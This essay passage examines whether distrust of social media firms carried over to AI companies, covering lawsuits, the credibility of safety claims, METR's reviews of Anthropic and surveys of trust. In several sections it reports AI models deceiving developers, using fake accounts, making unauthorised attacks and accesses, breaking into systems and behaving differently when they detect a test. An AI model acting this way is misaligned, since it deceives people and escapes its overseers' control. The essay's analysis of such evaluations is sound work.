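Much of the legal work against social media companies carried over to cases against AI companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center sues both. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the outside firm representing Kentucky in its chatbot case had played a leading role in opioid and social media litigation. These lawyers reused their arguments about design and deception and their methods of finding evidence.

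The most damaging exhibits against Meta came from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The complaints against OpenAI rely more on whistleblowers and the company's own admissions, and the states will presumably seek internal documents next. Any they find will concern OpenAI's conduct, so a legal method carried over from the Meta cases may give people good reason to distrust OpenAI itself.

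Private firms that represent states often work for a share of the winnings, and most attorneys general are elected. Meta's settlement gave both a reason to look for another defendant, even if Facebook had not made anyone distrust AI. Party affiliation also gives some reason to doubt that the suits express public distrust. Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although Republican voters are more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. By contrast, the 2023 litigation against Meta involved 42 attorneys general from both parties.

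It is unclear from the timing how much the victories over Meta contributed to the suits against AI companies. The eight suits came seven weeks after the settlement, but also about three months after the Hugging Face break-in. Florida sued two months after the verdicts, before both of those events, and never joined the settlement. Garcia sued a year and a half before the verdicts. Bereaved parents would probably have sued even if social media had never existed, because their children died after conversations with chatbots. But without the social media cases, they would have had fewer experienced lawyers to call and a less developed legal argument.

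Inherited distrust is most likely to appear in jurors' attitudes, but there is the least evidence about them. The law professor Jess Miers told Bloomberg that the Los Angeles verdict "perfectly reflects the animosity that people are feeling toward tech". But those jurors had spent five weeks hearing specifically about Meta and YouTube, and no jury appears to have decided a case over harm caused by a chatbot. Researchers could test for inherited distrust by running mock trials in which all jurors hear the same case against an AI company, but only half first learn of the verdicts against Meta.

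A company that expects jurors to be hostile may settle or change its product before trial, even if it is wrong about them. Similarly, a food company might drop a nano-sized additive because it fears a boycott. OpenAI and Character.AI both introduced parental controls after families sued them, but no jury has decided any of those cases.

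## Whether AI companies' safety claims are believed

The states suing OpenAI accuse it of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. AI companies also meet disbelief when they call their technology dangerous. A company can call a particular model safe enough to use and warn that AI could cause a catastrophe without contradicting itself, because such warnings are usually about models more powerful than today's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models as low, and a few weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. But someone who thinks technology companies say whatever suits them can dismiss the reassurance as public relations and the warning as marketing.

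### How much a reassurance is worth

Social media companies gave people good reason to doubt companies' reassurances. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health by connecting people. That September the Wall Street Journal published an internal slide in which Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety.

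People may conclude that a technology company will call its product safe almost regardless of whether it is. Suppose a company calls 95% of safe models safe, but also 80% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, it would call 175 safe, and 95 of those would be. Hearing the company's claim would therefore raise an undecided person's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 54%. If 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass an outside test, 90 of the 110 that pass are safe, so a pass would raise that person's confidence from 50% to 82%.

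The table also includes two other kinds of evidence and a listener who starts at 30% instead of 50% because of her experience with social media. All the rates are invented.

| Evidence | How often it occurs if the model is safe | How often it occurs if the model is unsafe | Belief that it is safe, starting from 50% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company says the model is safe | 95% | 80% | 54% | 34% |
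| The company does not say so | 5% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| The model passes an outside test | 90% | 20% | 82% | 66% |
| It passes, but there is an even chance that the tester passes everything | 95% | 60% | 61% | 40% |

The assumption that the company would vouch for 80% of its unsafe models matters most. If it vouched for only 10% of them, the undecided listener would be 90% confident after hearing its claim. A bad record in social media can therefore both lower people's starting belief and convince them that the company would say "safe" anyway. An outside test avoids much of this problem. The suspicious listener who hears that the model passed such a test ends up more confident (66%) than the undecided one who has only the company's word (54%).

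People change their beliefs much more when a company admits a problem or stays silent than when it reassures them, because companies seldom volunteer bad news about a product they want to sell.

### Warnings as marketing

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, saying that AI threatened human existence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within about ten years. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) called such statements "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. He pointed out that the industry had been raising alarms for years, for example about jobs, and complained that journalists repeated the round numbers without asking for evidence.

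The word "criti-hype" came to AI partly from arguments about social media. The historian Lee Vinsel coined it in 2021 to describe critics who turn a company's boasts about its technology into fears. One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about how social networks manipulate their users. The claim that Facebook's software could control people's minds would have appealed to its advertisers, just as the claim that an AI company's next model could overpower humanity might appeal to an investor.

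Others suspect that AI companies want rules that will hurt their competitors. Raphael Kahan (2026), a commentator for the Israeli news site Ynet, accepted that the dangers were real but noted that the companies were spending cash quickly, were under pressure from investors and faced a threat from free, open models, and that strict rules would hurt their rivals. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) thought the more immediate danger was that the people building AI would decide how to govern it. The suspicion exists on the right too. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, an article on a conservative blog, Stauffer (2026) noted that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations.

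People who remember Facebook's calls for regulation have a reason to ask what Anthropic or OpenAI would gain from the rules they support. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg published an article in the Washington Post asking governments for new rules on harmful content, elections and privacy. In 2021 he proposed that platforms should keep their Section 230 protection only if they had systems for finding and removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems, but a start-up would have had to build them. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, objected that changing the law would entrench Facebook's dominance.

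Suspicion of AI companies' safety claims also came from inside the social media industry, so not all of it carried over from distrust of companies like Facebook. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of spreading fear to capture AI regulation. Meta was giving away its models at the time, so strict rules would have hurt it.

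### Replies to the sceptics

A commercial motive makes a warning weaker evidence, but it does not make the warning false. A locksmith who wants to sell locks is more likely to warn about burglars even in a quiet neighbourhood, though there may still be burglars.

The warnings also seem to be sincere. Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the insiders sincerely believed they might be about to end humanity and were not just generating publicity. He added that their belief was no reason for anyone else to share it, since the people who work on AI safety mostly belong to one small intellectual community. This is a better objection than the charge of marketing, because people who aren't lying can still be wrong, and friends who read the same essays can make the same mistake.

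If AI companies' warnings of danger were marketing, they should at least please investors. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports signs that investors were reacting badly to them, and Coxon gave up his job. Facebook, by contrast, asked for rules on problems it was already widely blamed for, and did not tell its customers that its next product might kill them.

Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Hubinger fears this process could lead to catastrophe. Some evidence of it now exists, though it falls well short of a runaway process. A week after Jones's article, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding supports Anthropic's warning but also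 embarrasses the company, because Amodei was asking the industry to slow down while his own company sped up.

Many people judged the danger of AI separately from the companies describing it. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future quotes its director, Evan Greer: "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say." But she wanted people to believe them about the danger and demand strict regulation. NPR reported that in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries cited what "leading AI voices" were saying as a reason to act immediately. Steve Bannon, an adviser to Donald Trump, and Bernie Sanders both called for restrictions on AI at an event in Washington that week. Bode was less persuaded. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he thought the press's obsession with doomsday distracted people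 from a deadlier problem, which was that the regulators meant to protect the public no longer worked.

Most of these doubts do not clearly come from social media. Jones relies on earlier alarms about AI, and Kahan on the finances of AI companies in 2026. Greer's remark about billionaires sounds like a general suspicion of the very rich, which would cause distrust of both industries. Facebook's history probably made it easier to recognise when a company was asking for rules that suited it, but AI companies were also providing new examples through their own conduct. In the autumn, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and it could be read as self-serving. According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems.

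### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report was an unusually detailed reassurance. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. The report also lists reasons its claims might be wrong, including that models may notice more often than Anthropic thinks that they are being tested.

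Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked Anthropic's argument that this risk was low for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

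A safety test that finds no danger is reassuring only if it would have detected danger had there been any. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that there was probably no danger, but they based this on the model's limited capabilities. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

METR repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in 2026. In March it argued that models' awareness of being tested might undermine Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May it found that a February report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). In November METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

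METR's reviewers formed their doubts about Anthropic by examining its evidence, and none of their objections depends on what Facebook did. These objections may also give outsiders more reason to believe METR, because they suggest that it doesn't approve everything it reviews.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing unflattering facts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, a widely read blogger on AI, lists several from the August document, including an incident in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of the company for telling people things it could have kept quiet. As in the table, an admission is more informative than a reassurance. It makes the rest of the document more believable, but it also gives readers a new reason to worry about the models.

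### Who checks the checker?

METR's two reviews of the August report differed in how much METR could see and publish. In October it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but removed nothing. In November METR saw far more private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and the redactions are even good for safety if they keep competitors from speeding up, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

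*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued against this kind of reliance in September. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment tests, for example, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists need only trust them not to lie and can judge the difficult questions for themselves. Publication would also expose a reviewer who was incompetent or too friendly. People who can't check a forecast have to decide whether to trust whoever made it, as in the dispute over nuclear waste.

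Some people do not trust METR, whose role Amodei had compared to that of the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No." METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It has only about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its government supervisor.

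The last objection is the most serious because it would apply even if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. A reviewer who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient. If an undecided listener sees an even chance that the tester would pass anything, a passed test raises their confidence in the company's claim only to 61%, as the final row of the table shows. That is not much higher than the company's own word would raise it.

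Anthropic answered part of the complaint on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. It can still redact confidential information, as it did in November, but METR can say that Anthropic made redactions and whether they mattered. Six people are also few for a company of Anthropic's size.

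### A cancelled model as a costly signal

Any company can say its models are safe, so people often look at what a company gives up. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone whose claim was false would lose too much by doing it. Some expensive acts don't meet this definition. Amodei, for instance, included in a list of Anthropic's sacrifices a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That donation would cost a careless AI company just as much as a careful one, so it is little evidence of whether the models are safe.

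Cancelling a model over safety concerns can make a company's safety claims more credible, because a company that did not care about safety would be tempted to release the model and keep quiet about the tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Jackson notes that the announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

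How believable the cancellation is as a safety decision depends on what OpenAI lost. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It also kept the underlying model for use in later versions, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The cancellation therefore caused a few weeks' delay and some embarrassment.

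OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to hold the model back. Customers who want an agent to handle their email or write their code do not want one that lies to them and opens apps without permission, so a company interested only in profit might have cancelled the model too. The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI tests its products and acts on the results. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would act on dangers that would not bother a paying customer, such as a model that behaves well at work but helps someone attack a third party.

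GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, had problems of that kind. On the same day, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It made up identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the replacement scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. So the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet may not have been very high.

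Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a stunt to excite investors, but he disagreed. He gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but thought no private company should make such a decision alone. He cited OpenAI's repeated failures to control its models and its apparent delay of several weeks in telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. OpenAI earned that distrust, but his further argument, that competition tempts every company to release unsafe products, would apply even to a company with a spotless record.

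Anthropic's other sacrifices are similarly mixed evidence of its sincerity. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's list, which includes strict filters on biological questions, support for California's SB 53, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one. The filters are probably the best evidence. They turn away some legitimate customers every day, and a company that did not believe its warnings about biological weapons would have little reason to accept that loss, except perhaps to avoid blame after an attack.

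### The dismissals and the statement

On 9 October 2026, less than two weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

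Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. If the researchers passed on trade secrets that METR did not need, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint. But the effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Outside reviewers need insiders to tell them where to look, and the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If staff become cautious with reviewers, more unsafe models will pass review, and passing will be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

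The story resembles one that people who followed Facebook's troubles already know. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, revealed herself as the source of the internal documents behind the Wall Street Journal's reports. Someone who remembers her may side with the OpenAI researchers before hearing any details, and that distrust would be inherited from Facebook. Distrust of OpenAI because it fired people who worked with an outside evaluator would be earned, though it might prove mistaken if OpenAI's account is correct.

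Anthropic faced a more public rebuke on 18 November, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if it could not show its models were safe enough.

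Amodei had already answered much the same complaints from Calvin in October. He defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility, and said that spending on chips and faster research was ordinary business that had begun before his call to slow down. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leaders. That strategy is coherent, but it makes Anthropic's sincerity very hard to test, because a company that cared only about winning would also insist on staying in front.

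Calvin gave a more damaging example, a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In it, the company said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic retreated from the letter within weeks, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. This is one of the clearest cases of earned distrust in the AI industry.

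The signers of the November statement ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They are unlikely to have all had the same reasons, and some may just have enjoyed embarrassing Anthropic before it went public. But the statement's accusations are about Anthropic's own promises and conduct, and people would have made them even if social media had never existed.

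### Does outside review convince the public?

The arithmetic shows how much an outside test should change people's minds, but not whether it will. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, found that about three-quarters would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as independent checks and certification. This is weak evidence, because people were predicting their own reactions to checks in general, and few would tell an interviewer that checks made them less trusting. The survey was also a joint project with KPMG, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. No experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same AI safety claim with and without a real outside review.

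Nigeria's boycott of the polio vaccine suggests that who reviews a safety claim strongly affects whether people believe it. Foreign tests of the vaccine did not end the boycott, but the support of local religious leaders helped to end it.

METR's reviews are most likely to convince people who follow AI closely and know that METR has criticised Anthropic. Anthropic chose METR itself, and someone who distrusts the whole industry may see only a small organisation whose staff have friends at the companies and desks in Anthropic's office. A government body such as the AI Security Institute avoids some of these objections, but only among people who trust the government. For people who don't, a reviewer chosen by the companies' critics might be more persuasive, as Muslim clerics were in northern Nigeria.

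## Cases where distrust of the old helped the new

Distrust of an older technology or institution can also help a newer one, if people see the newer one as a way to avoid the older. A homebuyer who no longer trusts banks may borrow from an online lender instead. The newer one then gains from the older one's bad record, whereas among American liberals, trust in Covid-19 vaccines seems to have spread to other vaccines. The best evidence comes from mortgages. It is much less clear that distrust of something older led people to trust or use cryptocurrency, AI moderators or chatbots.

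### Did distrust of banks create their rivals?

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people lost trust in banks, and fintech companies, which offer financial services through apps and websites, grew quickly. A common explanation is that the distrust caused the growth. In *Trust in Finance and Consumer Fintech Adoption*, Okat, Paaso and Pursiainen (2022) tested this explanation for four products: cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, robo-advisers (programs that manage investments), peer-to-peer lending (people lending to one another without a bank), and non-bank payment apps.

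In 2019 and 2020, 4,897 people from a representative panel of Dutch households rated how trustworthy most banks were on a scale from 1 to 10 and said which products they had used. The comparison accounted for people's age, sex, income, education and occupation, and how urban their area was.

People who trust banks may differ from others in ways surveys don't measure, so Okat and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2022 with about 5,200 people in Britain and the United States. Everyone described being mistreated by friends or family, and then at work. A random half then described mistreatment by a bank or other financial institution, while the rest described mistreatment by another kind of company, such as an airline. Everyone then rated their interest in products they did not already use.

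| Product | Dutch respondents who had used it | How much more common it was among people who trusted banks | Change in interest after recalling mistreatment by a bank (scale up to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 3.8% | −0.8 points | +0.03 |
| Peer-to-peer lending and other crowdfunding | 1.7% | +0.5 points | +0.04 |
| Robo-advisers | 0.3% | Too few users to tell | +0.02 |
| Non-bank payments | 9.4% | +2.5 points | −0.09 |
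| Stocks and other risky investments | 14.3% | +3.4 points | −0.11 (stocks only) |

The third column compares people whose trust in banks was one standard deviation above average (about 8.6 out of 10) with people one standard deviation below it (about 4.7). If distrust drove people to fintech, the three fintech figures in that column would be negative and the four in the last column positive. Only cryptocurrency fits this pattern in both columns, and neither of its figures is clearly different from zero. Non-bank payments were reliably more popular with people who trusted banks. Okat and colleagues point out that Dutch payment apps have close ties to banks. Tikkie, one of the most popular, belongs to the bank ABN Amro.

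In the second experiment, Okat and colleagues paid a Finnish investment website to publish five articles likely to stir distrust, including one on British banks compensating customers for mis-sold insurance. The articles contained random links to older pieces on fintech or traditional investments. Readers of the five articles clicked on much the same links as readers of ordinary articles, though slightly less on stocks and property and slightly more on cryptocurrency. These differences fit the common story, although Okat and colleagues count them against it. Readers had chosen which article to open, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

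None of the three studies supports the story about 2008, but they are a weak test of it. Okat and colleagues collected their data more than a decade after the crisis, in countries with few recent major banking scandals. The first experiment also barely changed trust in banks. Participants who recalled mistreatment by a bank rated banks at 43.9 out of 100, compared with 45.8 in the other group, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. If distrust of banks had a fairly strong effect on interest in cryptocurrency, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, such a small change in trust would raise interest by about 0.04 on the seven-point scale. The measured rise was 0.03, with a margin of error of plus or minus 0.12, which is too imprecise to distinguish a fairly strong effect from none.

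Other research offers little support for the common claim that distrust of traditional finance drives people to cryptocurrency. *Distrust or speculation?* (2022) used a representative American survey and found no evidence that distrust of regulated finance motivated cryptocurrency investors, who were no more worried than other people about the security of cash or commercial banking. Zamora-Pérez, in *Who owns crypto in the euro area?*, surveyed 39,507 adults and found that owners were typically young, male and financially active, so they don't seem to have been turning away from traditional finance. Many buyers may simply hope that the price will rise, even though promoters present cryptocurrency as a way around banks and governments.

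### The Wells Fargo scandal

In 2016 US regulators fined Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks, $185 million for opening millions of fake accounts. Yang (2021), in *Trust as an Entry Barrier*, used the scandal as a natural experiment. Wells Fargo held a larger share of bank deposits in some counties than in others, so she could compare how trust and borrowing changed in places more and less exposed to the news.

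For each standard deviation of extra exposure, the probability that a person trusted banks fell by 10%, and the probability that a borrower chose a fintech mortgage lender rose by 2%. Fintech lenders had about 8% of the mortgage market in 2016, so the 2% rise amounts to only about 0.16 percentage points.

Yang's checks make other explanations less likely. Before the scandal, fintech use had not grown faster in the exposed counties. After it, fintech use did not grow faster in counties where JPMorgan Chase, a mortgage lender of similar size, held a larger share of deposits. Most types of lender rejected no more applications than before, so a cutback in bank lending probably does not explain the shift to fintech. Trust fell more and fintech use rose more in counties with more non-Republican voters, who trusted banks less to begin with. The published version of the paper (2025) reports the same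 pattern.

People in exposed counties also became less likely to borrow from banks other than Wells Fargo, even though those banks had not opened the fake accounts. Like the French makers of Vacherin Mont d'Or, the other banks suffered probably because customers saw them as similar to the one at fault. The scandal helped lenders that were not banks.

These cases are the best evidence for a distinction between a continuation of an old technology and a replacement for it. People distrust a continuation because they see it as more of what they already distrust. A replacement can gain from the bad record of the people or institutions they distrust, because it seems to offer the same service without them. An online mortgage lender, for example, is a replacement because the borrower gets a similar loan without dealing with a bank.

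Yang's result is compatible with the Dutch survey, which included only 85 people who had used crowdfunding and could easily have missed an effect as small as the one she found. Okat and colleagues also cite an American study in which more people lent money through peer-to-peer platforms in states where trust in banks was low. Distrust of banks evidently can lead some customers to go elsewhere. But nobody has shown that it explains much of the growth of fintech after 2008, and quicker decisions and lower costs are obvious alternative explanations.

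### Machines in place of human moderators

Social media companies use both people and software to find posts that break their rules. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied who trusts the software. They told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a new moderation system. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation and then saw one of four posts, which the system either had or had not flagged. They also learned whether AI, a person or both had made the decision. They then answered questions about their trust in AI and in other people, their politics and their experience with technology.

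People who distrusted others tended to trust an AI's decisions more, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*. Molina and Sundar think these people assume, as a rule of thumb, that machines are accurate, objective and free of ideological bias. Experienced users of technology tended to trust AI less because they thought machines miss the nuances of human language.

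The study fits the idea of a replacement, since software can take over a moderator's job without a moderator's prejudices. However, the study randomized what participants saw but not how much they distrusted other people, so another trait could explain the link. That distrust was also a general attitude to people, and may be unrelated to how well human moderators have done the job.

Conservatives also trusted AI moderation more. Molina and Sundar suggest this may be because they distrust the mainstream media and social media companies. But a social media company would normally own the AI and decide what it removes, so distrust of the company can increase trust in the AI only if people see the AI as independent of the company.

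In Schepman and Rodway's British survey, by contrast, people who distrusted corporations thought worse of AI. Both results make sense if it matters whom people distrust. People may think better of a machine if they distrust the people it replaces, but they will probably think worse of it if they distrust the people who control it.

### Chatbots and elected representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, surveys about 1,000 people around the world every two months. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* summarises seven rounds of the survey, covering more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58% of people "trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives". It also reports that 55% trust chatbots, while about 34% trust the companies that make them.

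Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, 58% of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. At least 30% must therefore have trusted chatbots but not officials. People weren't asked to choose between the two, so the share who trusted chatbots more would be 58% only by coincidence, because some people may trust both, or distrust both, to different degrees.

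Direct comparisons gave lower figures. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 37% thought that AI could decide matters for them better than the politicians who represent them. Even fewer were willing to hand over the decision, 3.7% according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*. Very few people seem to want a chatbot to govern them, even though many want its advice.

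Participants came from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, and Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, describes how it filled regional quotas in proportion to world population. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked the result for the project. After he corrected for country, sex and age, the roughly 1,000 people in each round gave only as much information as a well-balanced sample of 189, and rural people were severely under-represented. A sample of 189 has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance in sampling cannot explain a 30-point gap between chatbots and politicians.

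A bigger worry is that people who take online surveys for money are probably unusually keen on AI. About half of the project's participants used AI daily by choice, while only 11% of American adults used chatbots daily in 2026 (AP-NORC, 2026). The countries and questions differ, but a sample with so many regular users will tend to overstate how much the public trusts chatbots.

### Are the surveys measuring the same thing?

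Differences in question wording might partly explain why people reported more trust in chatbots than in the companies that make them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people rated whether chatbots would "act in their best interests", while for AI companies they rated whether the companies would "do what is right". Someone could expect helpful answers from a chatbot and still think its maker does wrong by selling data or putting people out of work. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36.9% actively distrusted AI companies and only 15.5% distrusted chatbots.

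The comparison with politicians uses the same words but is unfair in another way, because a chatbot serves one user at a time, whereas a representative must weigh that user's interests against everyone else's. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University quoted by CleanTechnica, noted that chatbots are always available and patient, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. People may therefore trust chatbots because they are pleasant to use, and might do so even if they admired their government.

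Other questions produce much smaller gaps, or none. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,501 Americans, in which 37% trusted AI searches to give reliable information and 31% trusted information from the US government. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) cites a poll in which people trusted AI about as little as they trusted politicians. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, found that AI was among the most distrusted industries that the polling firm Morning Consult tracks. People apparently answer differently when asked about "my chatbot", "AI" and "the AI industry".

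Even a perfect survey of this kind would only compare trust in chatbots with trust in politicians, not show that people trust chatbots because they distrust politicians. If distrust of politicians leads people to trust chatbots instead, the people who distrust their representatives most should trust chatbots most. If some people are just more trusting than others, those who trust one should tend to trust the other. The project publishes its data, so researchers could check which pattern holds.

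Recent changes in American politics offer a rough test of whether distrust of government pushes people towards AI. AP-NORC found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. If distrust had this effect, Democrats' opinion of AI should have improved more, but in Harris's 2026 poll Republicans more often said theirs had improved.

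Democrats may not see AI as an alternative to a government that promotes it so strongly. A chatbot can replace a civil servant as a source of advice and still look like a continuation of the technology industry, or of the administration that supports it. That may well be true, but researchers could then explain any result after the fact by saying that people saw the newcomer as a continuation when distrust hurt it and as a replacement when distrust helped it. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would have to ask people how they see a new technology before a scandal hits the old one, and then check whose trust in the new one rises and whose falls.
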